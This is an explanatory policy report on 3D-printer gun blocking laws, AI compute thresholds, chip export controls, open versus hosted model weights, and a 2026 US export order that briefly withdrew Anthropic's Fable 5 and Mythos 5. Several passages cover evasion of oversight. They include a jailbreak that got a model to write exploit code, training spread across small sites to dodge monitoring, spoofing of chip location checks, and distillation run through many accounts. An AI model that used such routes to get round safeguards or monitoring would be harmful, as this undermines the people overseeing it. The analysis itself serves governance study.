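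The federal count does not show how many of the guns were 3D-printed, but most ghost guns in this period were built from kits. Companies such as Polymer80 sold sets of parts with an almost finished frame, the main body of the gun. Sellers claimed an unfinished frame was not legally a firearm, so they sold the kits without serial numbers or background checks.

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives changed its definition of a firearm to include kits and unfinished frames that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The court found that the law covers at least some of these products, which was enough to defeat the challengers' argument that it could never cover them. Disputes about particular kits remain possible. The rule does not stop people who may lawfully own guns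 from making their own.

Controls on kits may have helped in California. The Committee on Public Safety reports that the state's police recovered three ghost guns linked to suspected crime in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021. By 2025 the number had fallen 37% from 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). But recoveries peaked in late 2021 and early 2022, before either California's restrictions on kits or the federal rule took effect, so something else must have started the decline.

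Printed guns are a smaller but growing part of the problem. The Judiciary Committee cites a finding by Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, that recoveries of printed guns in about 20 cities rose by about 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, from roughly 30 to 325. Fortune (2026) reports that police believe a printed gun was used to kill the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Restrictions on kits may push some people towards printing, since a printer owner does not need a kit seller.

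### State laws on 3D printers

Six states tightened their rules on printed or unmarked guns in 2026, according to News From The States, and California followed in September. Most of these laws apply to people who make guns or share the files. New York and California went further by regulating the printers.

| State | Measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Part of the state budget law | Bans the sale of 3D printers without blocking technology, once the state has issued standards | Signed 27 May 2026, ban not yet in force |
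| California | AB 2047 | Bans such sales if an outside body publishes a workable standard | Signed 26 September 2026, ban not yet in force |
| Washington | HB 2321 | Would have required blocking technology from July 2027 | Died 12 March 2026 |
| Colorado | HB 1144 | Restricts the printing of guns and parts but does not regulate printers | Signed 4 May 2026 |
| New York | S 3562 | Would require background checks on buyers of printers that can make guns | In committee |

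Washington State dropped the printer requirement, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026), but passed a separate law against printed ghost guns. Everytown says campaigners in Colorado want lawmakers to add a blocking requirement in the next session.

The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines blocking technology as anything that stops a printer from starting a job until software has checked the file and found no gun or illegal gun part. The law also covers computer-controlled machines that cut objects out of solid material. Experts in printing, AI, security and gun regulation must recommend standards within a year of their first meeting, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. The state may build a restricted library of gun files to help developers train and test the software.

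If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not issue rules until they find that it is. Otherwise, the sales ban starts a year after the state issues the rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). The deadlines add up to about three years, so the ban might not begin until mid-2029. Licensed gunsmiths can apply for an exemption.

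California lawmakers weakened their bill before passing it. The June version set a firm date of December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the blocking technology to make guns. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), contains neither provision. Instead, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether the standards organisation ASTM International has published a standard for the technology. If a published standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own rules, and the sales ban follows a year later. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

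*California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026), a trade press article, says that ASTM will never publish a standard because reliable detection is impossible, which would leave the law without effect. But Committee on Public Safety staff had heard in June that a standard was due a few months before September 2028. If it is published then, the ban could still take effect by about mid-2031.

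### Arguments over print blocking

Supporters want to prevent guns from being printed illegally. California already forbids anyone except a licensed manufacturer to print one, but police usually discover the offence only when they find the gun. The California Police Chiefs Association told the Committee on Public Safety that home printing bypasses the safeguards that keep guns from people who are barred from owning them. Everytown, which sponsored the bill, pointed to teenagers who print guns they are too young to buy. In February 2026 police arrested a San Jose teenager who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns.

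Another of the supporters' examples is weaker. Police in Santa Rosa seized three printers and 167 guns, but 150 of the guns had had their serial numbers removed. Most of these were therefore probably made in factories, and controls on printers would not have stopped anyone from getting them.

Everytown says the technology already exists, but staff of the Committee on Public Safety could not find any performance standards for it, so there is no agreed way to test that claim.

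Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, told Fortune that his group supports both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work". He called it mainly a political statement, because criminals would change their designs or print elsewhere. Printer retailers, aerospace firms and other companies opposed the California bill outright. The final law gives them more reason to worry, because it drops the June version's exemption for printers made only for industrial customers. It exempts only printers used for entertainment props, although the department may add further exceptions.

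The bill's opponents also included groups that rarely agree, such as the National Rifle Association and the American Civil Liberties Union's California branch. Gun owners' groups say the bill burdens lawful hobbyists and violates the right to bear arms. The Judiciary Committee thought a challenge based on that right was unlikely to succeed, since the bill regulates machines and their sale, but it was less sure how courts would treat the free-speech questions.

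Civil-liberties groups object most strongly to the scanning. A coalition of them told the Committee on Public Safety that printers lack the computing power to check designs, so manufacturers would have to check files on their own servers, where they could see every customer's work, including medical devices and equipment for protests. The coalition also fears that governments would later extend the list of forbidden objects. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) adds that manufacturers could use the requirement to lock customers into their own software, and that New York's expert group is not required to work in public.

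### Why banknotes are easier to block

Built-in controls work best when the machine has to recognise something specific that few people have a lawful reason to make, such as a banknote.

| | Banknotes | Guns and gun parts |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine must recognise | A limited number of official designs | Any shape that could work as a gun part |
| Who designs it | Central banks, which want machines to recognise it | Many people, some of whom want to avoid detection |
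| Law | Counterfeiting is a crime everywhere | Making a gun at home is legal in some states |
| Makers of the machines | A few large copier and software companies | Many companies, and hobbyists who build their own |
| Later check | Cashiers and banks examine the note | Often none until police find the gun |

These controls depend most on the designer's cooperation. A forged note has to look like the original or nobody will accept it, so a good copy is likely to include the features that detectors recognize. A gun part only has to work, so it doesn't need to match any earlier design, and harmless objects can have a similar shape. Rory Mir of EFF told Fortune that stricter software would block more harmless objects, such as some ordinary pipes.

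Even a small error rate would affect many users. Suppose that the world's 3 million 3D printers each run 100 jobs a year, and that 10,000 of those 300 million jobs are for gun parts. Software that caught every gun part but wrongly blocked 0.1% of other jobs would stop about 300,000 harmless ones, or 97% of all the jobs it blocked. Banknotes are easier for copiers to recognize because central banks chose patterns that rarely appear on anything else.

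Built-in controls also depend on owners leaving them alone. Most people never think about the banknote detector because it doesn't interfere with their work. But owners of 3D printers often modify their machines and use open-source software, which anyone can change. A blocker that often interrupted harmless jobs would give them a reason to remove it, even if they had no interest in guns. DNA synthesizers raise a similar problem, but their manufacturers can withhold refills of specialised chemicals. 3D printer manufacturers can't cut off supplies in the same way, because many companies sell printing plastic.

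Software that blocked only widely shared gun files might still be useful. It could stop a teenager with an unmodified printer, much as the banknote detector discourages casual counterfeiters, but it would do little about experienced makers or the millions of printers already in use. To show how many guns it prevented, police would need to record how each recovered gun was made, and the Justice Department's published total does not separate printed guns from the rest.

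## AI training: compute thresholds and chip controls

Before a developer trains an AI model, regulators can find out how much computing the training will take, but they can't test the model for dangerous abilities. Laws in the European Union and several American states therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, to decide which developers face extra duties. The United States also restricts exports of the chips that perform those operations. Both controls depend on dangerous models needing a lot of computing, but the amount needed for any given ability is falling quickly.

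### Why regulators chose compute

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it works through a huge body of text. A common approximation of the compute required is:

*operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens*

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens, so it can estimate before training starts whether the model will cross a legal threshold.

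*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large-scale training is detectable because it uses thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas anyone can copy data and code. The operations used in training are also easy to count. Finally, a few companies dominate important stages of chip production, including making the machines that print the circuits.

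Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A project of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 290 chips over the same period, and those would be much easier to hide.

Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from the rules, partly to protect privacy, although they accept that this would miss some dangerous specialised models.

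### What the thresholds trigger

| Law | Threshold | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report, and a safety framework if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
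| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Enacted |

Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A 2023 federal order also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with one a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

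The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a "systemic risk", but a company can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. California's threshold is fixed, but it counts compute from later training as well as the first stage, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

California requires AI developers to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law does not specify how safe a model must be. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as a way to collect evidence for later policy, since companies have much of the expertise and governments can check what they disclose.

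A rough compute threshold is good enough for a reporting requirement. If it catches a harmless model, the developer writes an unnecessary report. A threshold for banning training would have to be much more accurate.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress means better training methods that let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. It is separate from the falling price of chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, cites an estimate of threefold a year and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of threefold to 60-fold. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI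 law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold fall takes:

*months for a tenfold fall = 12 ÷ log₁₀(g)*

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until it needs 10²⁵ operations | Operations needed after three years |
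|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (doubling every 16 months) | 53 months | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 4-fold | 20 months | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

At the sixfold rate, a capability that takes just enough training compute to reach California's threshold today would fall below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, in about 15 months. After three years, training a model with that capability would take about 130 H100 chips running for 100 days.

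The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about when two models are equally capable. Developers may tune newer models to do well on the tests used for comparison, which would exaggerate progress. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many techniques are like this, small developers will catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

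The computer export limits of the 1990s came to cover ordinary machines as hardware improved. A fixed threshold for AI training can likewise become too broad, but it can also become too narrow. Growing budgets push more models above it, and Kilpatrick Townsend cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI of about ten models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026. Better algorithms also let equally capable models stay below it. The Reason Foundation warns that an unchanged threshold would miss efficient new models while still catching inefficient old ones.

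### Most Claude models fall below California's threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress and says public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high.

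The low figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. By early March 2025, Anthropic had told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a passage from Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Many of Anthropic's later models still had not reached 10²⁶ by late 2026.

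Anthropic can still fall under the California law. The National Law Review explains that a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, so one such model is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's biggest models probably exceed the threshold. But the law's definition of a "frontier model" excludes any model below the threshold, even one more capable than last year's largest model.

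Most of these models may still be above the EU's lower threshold, though Anthropic has not published a figure for each one. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the state's definitions. The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to amend the law to adopt them.

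### What could replace a compute threshold

**Pretraining loss.** In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average surprise at each token:

*loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)*

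Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, is another way to express the same result. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A better model has a lower perplexity, even if its training took fewer operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for tracking progress.

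The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has a model practise tasks and reinforces what works. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Companies also measure loss on different text, which makes their figures hard to compare. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could encourage more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

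**Capability tests** measure what regulators care about, but a developer can run them only once it has a model to test. They are also becoming harder to design. The testing organisation METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on some tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Testers need skilled people to spend days on each such task to compare models with people.

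A model's test results can also depend on how much compute the tester lets it use. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, says some models keep improving when given more compute per task than they ever had in training. A regulator with a small testing budget could therefore underestimate what a rich user could do with the same model.

**Company size and spending.** California already uses revenue to decide who must publish a safety framework. A rule based on spending would also be hard for the largest developers to avoid, so they would stay under supervision whatever algorithms they used. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A spending rule would not stop a small company from matching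 last year's best models on a much smaller budget.

**Research compute.** Companies also use chips to test new training methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for restricting this use and describes a simple model of how it affects progress:

*software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

In this model, halving research compute while keeping labour constant would slow algorithmic progress by about 27%, and a tenfold cut would slow it by about 65%. The exponents are assumptions, but the model illustrates how limiting chips, unlike setting a threshold on finished AI models, could slow algorithmic progress.

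A company could evade such a limit by relabelling its capabilities research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore err towards counting an activity as capabilities work. They exclude some safety and product work so that companies can still use their remaining compute for it.

Anthropic's proposal combines tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. This approach would be harder to game than a single number such as a compute threshold, but also harder to write into law because evaluators would have to use judgement.

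### Chip exports, smuggling and location checks

American export controls apply before training begins, by limiting who can get the chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell chips to China if they exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with connections slow enough to avoid the licence requirement. The department closed this gap a year later by removing connection speed from its test.

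The policy has changed repeatedly since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export limits for most of the world, with countries sorted into three groups, but the Trump administration cancelled the limits that May. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's powerful H200, and began to consider them case by case.

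Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers got between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite the controls, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s and worked together, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. But the chips probably went to many different buyers, which would make a single huge project difficult.

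Criminal cases support the broad picture, though not a precise number. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said others in the wider network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, a deception similar to those Khan's nuclear suppliers relied on.

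A chip that could prove its location would be harder to divert. A trusted server could send it a coded challenge, which only that chip could answer, and time the reply:

*maximum distance = signal speed × time for the round trip ÷ 2*

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. This location check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret code and uses it to reply from another machine.

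The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed making location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. Nvidia announced its own location software that December, but installing it is optional. Barnett argues that checks must always be on and that a chip should not work unless its location can be verified.

A chip that stops working when a check fails effectively contains a remote off switch. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in 2025 that such switches would give hackers a way in, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. A check that only reported the chip's location would carry less of this risk, but governments would still have to find and recover smuggled chips.

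### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still stop the development of more advanced AI if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett's test case is an international agreement that the institute has proposed for this purpose. Under the agreement, governments would ban training above a set amount of compute, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that weakened the ban. Existing models could remain in use.

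Several developments could defeat such a plan:

- **Untracked chips.** Smuggling and lawful sales spread chips to more places, and governments may be unwilling to let inspectors into military data centres. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for a hidden project.
- **Distributed training.** Developers could train one large model across many small sites, each below the size that governments monitor. Regulators could limit the memory at unmonitored sites or ask internet providers to look for unusual data traffic, but a skilled developer might disguise it.
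- **Cheaper training.** Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and so monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, control through compute would probably be impossible.
- **Models that need few chips to run.** Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it can take only a few. If a dangerous model already exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

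These problems make each other worse. For example, cheaper training makes a smuggled stock of chips more useful. Some of the problems are also much harder to reverse than others. Governments might fix a monitoring system that someone had found a way around, but Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to undo, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem either. The parameters of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training already spreads many copies across a data centre. A government that deleted every copy it had might still be unable to prove this to a rival, since inspectors would have no physical material to weigh as they do in nuclear inspections.

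Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett's recommendations include tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, requiring companies to report capabilities, and selling small customers remote access instead of chips. Barnett expects these measures to cost little compared with the option they preserve, but gives no estimate.

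Uncertainty about the danger also makes it harder to justify burdensome restrictions. Barnett's argument is strongest for measures such as reporting and chip tracking, which would be useful under many policies and which governments could later drop. It is weaker for restrictions on research, which would impose heavy burdens before anyone had shown that a particular method was dangerous.

### Buying time and paying for it

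Even temporary compute controls could lengthen the adaptation buffer, giving governments more time to prepare. Like the wait between large and small developers, the delay depends on a ratio and on how fast the compute requirement falls. Here the ratio is between the compute a dangerous model needs and the compute someone can use without being noticed.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train and a hidden project can manage only 10²⁴. If algorithmic progress reduces the requirement threefold a year, the project could train the model in about four years. At sixfold a year it would take about two years and seven months, and at 60-fold a little more than one year. If research restrictions cut the rate to twofold, it would take more than six and a half years, provided the hidden project did not grow.

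Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the gap may be smaller than people thought. backslashN cites Plan A, which proposes publishing new algorithms while monitoring every group of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If leading models need less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, unmonitored chips will become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that a pause in development could not last as long because secret projects would be easier.

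Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. For example, if Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still need 10²⁶. These figures are guesses, since Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train its largest models. Compute controls could delay most groups even if they no longer delayed a government with tens of thousands of chips.

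Critics of the controls can point to several possible harms. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, and that controlling who gets compute could concentrate power. Selling small customers remote access instead of chips would make them more dependent on large cloud companies. Barnett says that if governments did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch chips off and let inspectors confirm they were off, which would also end the lawful uses of those chips.

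Export controls have already cost American companies sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the government restricted a chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said they had encouraged Chinese competitors. Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, and China was trying to build its own chip industry before the controls began. But if the controls help new chipmakers grow outside the existing supply chain, chip production will become less concentrated and compute will be harder to control.

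## AI models in use: hosted access and published weights

Compute thresholds and chip controls apply before or while an AI model is trained. After that, oversight depends mainly on how people access the model. With a hosted model, the owner keeps the files and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the owner publishes the parameters, also called weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model.

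When a company hosts an AI model, a government can restrict access to the model by regulating the company. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models worldwide, three days after releasing them. An order could not have recalled an open-weight model in the same way.

### What an owner gives up by publishing

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the controls that developers lose for good when they publish a model's weights.

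| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking identity | The owner can check users before giving them access | People who run their own copy face no check |
| Keeping records | The owner can log requests and look for misuse | The owner cannot see what happens on private copies |
| Refusing requests | The owner trains the model to refuse and adds separate filters | Users can often undo the training and leave out the filters |
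| Fixing a weakness | One update protects against every user | Old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawing the model | The owner can switch it off within hours | Nobody can recall the copies |

Tech Policy Press points out that customers can also weaken a hosted model's safeguards by giving it extra training. But the model's owner can see that training and stop it.

With open weights, a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone, and researchers can study how the model works inside. Users also know that the developer can't change or withdraw a model they rely on. For the same reason, the developer can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

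Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows how tightly a host can control the use of its model. Claude Fable 5 runs with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a wider margin for error. Polygraph examiners face the same choice between false alarms and missed spies, but here a false alarm does little harm, because the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

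Users still look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic expects people to find some of each eventually, so it also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this policy harms the company's relations with customers.

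### Distillation

Developers can copy some of a model's abilities even when its weights are secret. In distillation, a developer sends one model, the teacher, a large number of questions and trains another model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers. This works like pretraining, except that the text to predict comes from the teacher. The student learns from worked answers that would have been expensive to produce in any other way.

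Suppose a rival wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the host charges $25 per million tokens (an invented price). The answers cost $25,000 in total. If the rival spreads the work over 1,000 accounts, each one spends only $25 and looks like an ordinary customer, so the host has to notice that the accounts belong together. Distillation narrows the gap between the rival's model and the host's, but the rival still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

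Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling another company's model is disputed. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, defended distillation as a long-standing research technique that should not be confused with theft (Fortune, 2026). Washington was then debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released that month. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek systematically query its models to copy their abilities.

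If the student is an open-weight model, the host's identity checks, logs and filters do not apply to the copied abilities. A host that wants to slow their spread therefore has to watch for bulk copying as well as dangerous requests.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government was already considering more control over new models. In May 2026, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed reports that the Trump administration planned to vet the most advanced models before release. Their discussion, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, also covered how Anthropic's earlier Mythos model had changed the administration's view of the risks. On 2 June the president issued an executive order on AI innovation and security.

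On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could access either model. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

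The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Prompted in this way, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that the finding was too minor to justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish evidence to check it against. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

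On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models and report malicious activity to the government.

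Anthropic's own account of its commitments is more specific:

- It will give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with other companies towards a shared voluntary standard.

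It also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans. A computer exporter in the 1990s at least had a delivery address, but the host of an AI model may have only an email address and a payment card. A host could ask every customer for a passport, but that would be a heavy burden for people who mostly want help with emails and code.

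*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the government could hardly sustain the restriction while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests were right, blocking Fable 5 did very little to keep this ability from attackers. However, the order did get the government commitments that it had no legal power to demand.

Critics also saw damage abroad. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models and showed that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls", and that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to control their own fate. Advertisements show what companies thought would sell, but neither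 source gives a figure for how many customers switched.

### Is access an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This order covered every foreigner in the world, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

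Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter's legal basis was doubtful in several ways. One rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence users from a list of countries that includes Russia and China, and the letter did not explain how that rule was relevant to users elsewhere.

The larger question is whether someone who types a request and reads the reply has received an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A Fable user, like a cloud computing customer, uses a remote system, and never sees the model's weights or code.

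The government could answer that access is equivalent to release because a rival with enough of a model's answers can rebuild part of the model through distillation. The essay cites the treatment of object code, the form in which computers run software, as a precedent against this. Skilled engineers can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from this kind of export. If that laborious reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

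The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has instead suggested treating individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. This fits the facts better in one respect, because the user plainly receives the answer. According to another Just Security article, leading models can probably produce technical information that export law controls, but lawmakers designed the rules for separate transfers between known parties, while models produce unlimited new text for people who may be anonymous. In any case, the June letter restricted the models as a whole and named no particular answers.

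Handing over a model's weights would probably count as a release under export rules. But in May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the Biden administration rule that had created an export category for model weights. The rules also exempt software that is already widely published, which would seem to cover any weights that people can freely download. Export law is therefore weakest for freely downloadable weights, which are also the hardest for a government to get back.

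The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, which may leave the legal question for another case.

### How far open-weight models lag

The preparation time that hosting provides depends on how soon an equally capable open-weight model appears. In July 2026 AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyberattack abilities, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to estimate a general lag of four to eight months.

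For the cyber estimate, AISI matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well, then compared release dates. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels from technical novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated computer networks in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. One has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI averaged each model's results over ten runs.

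| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
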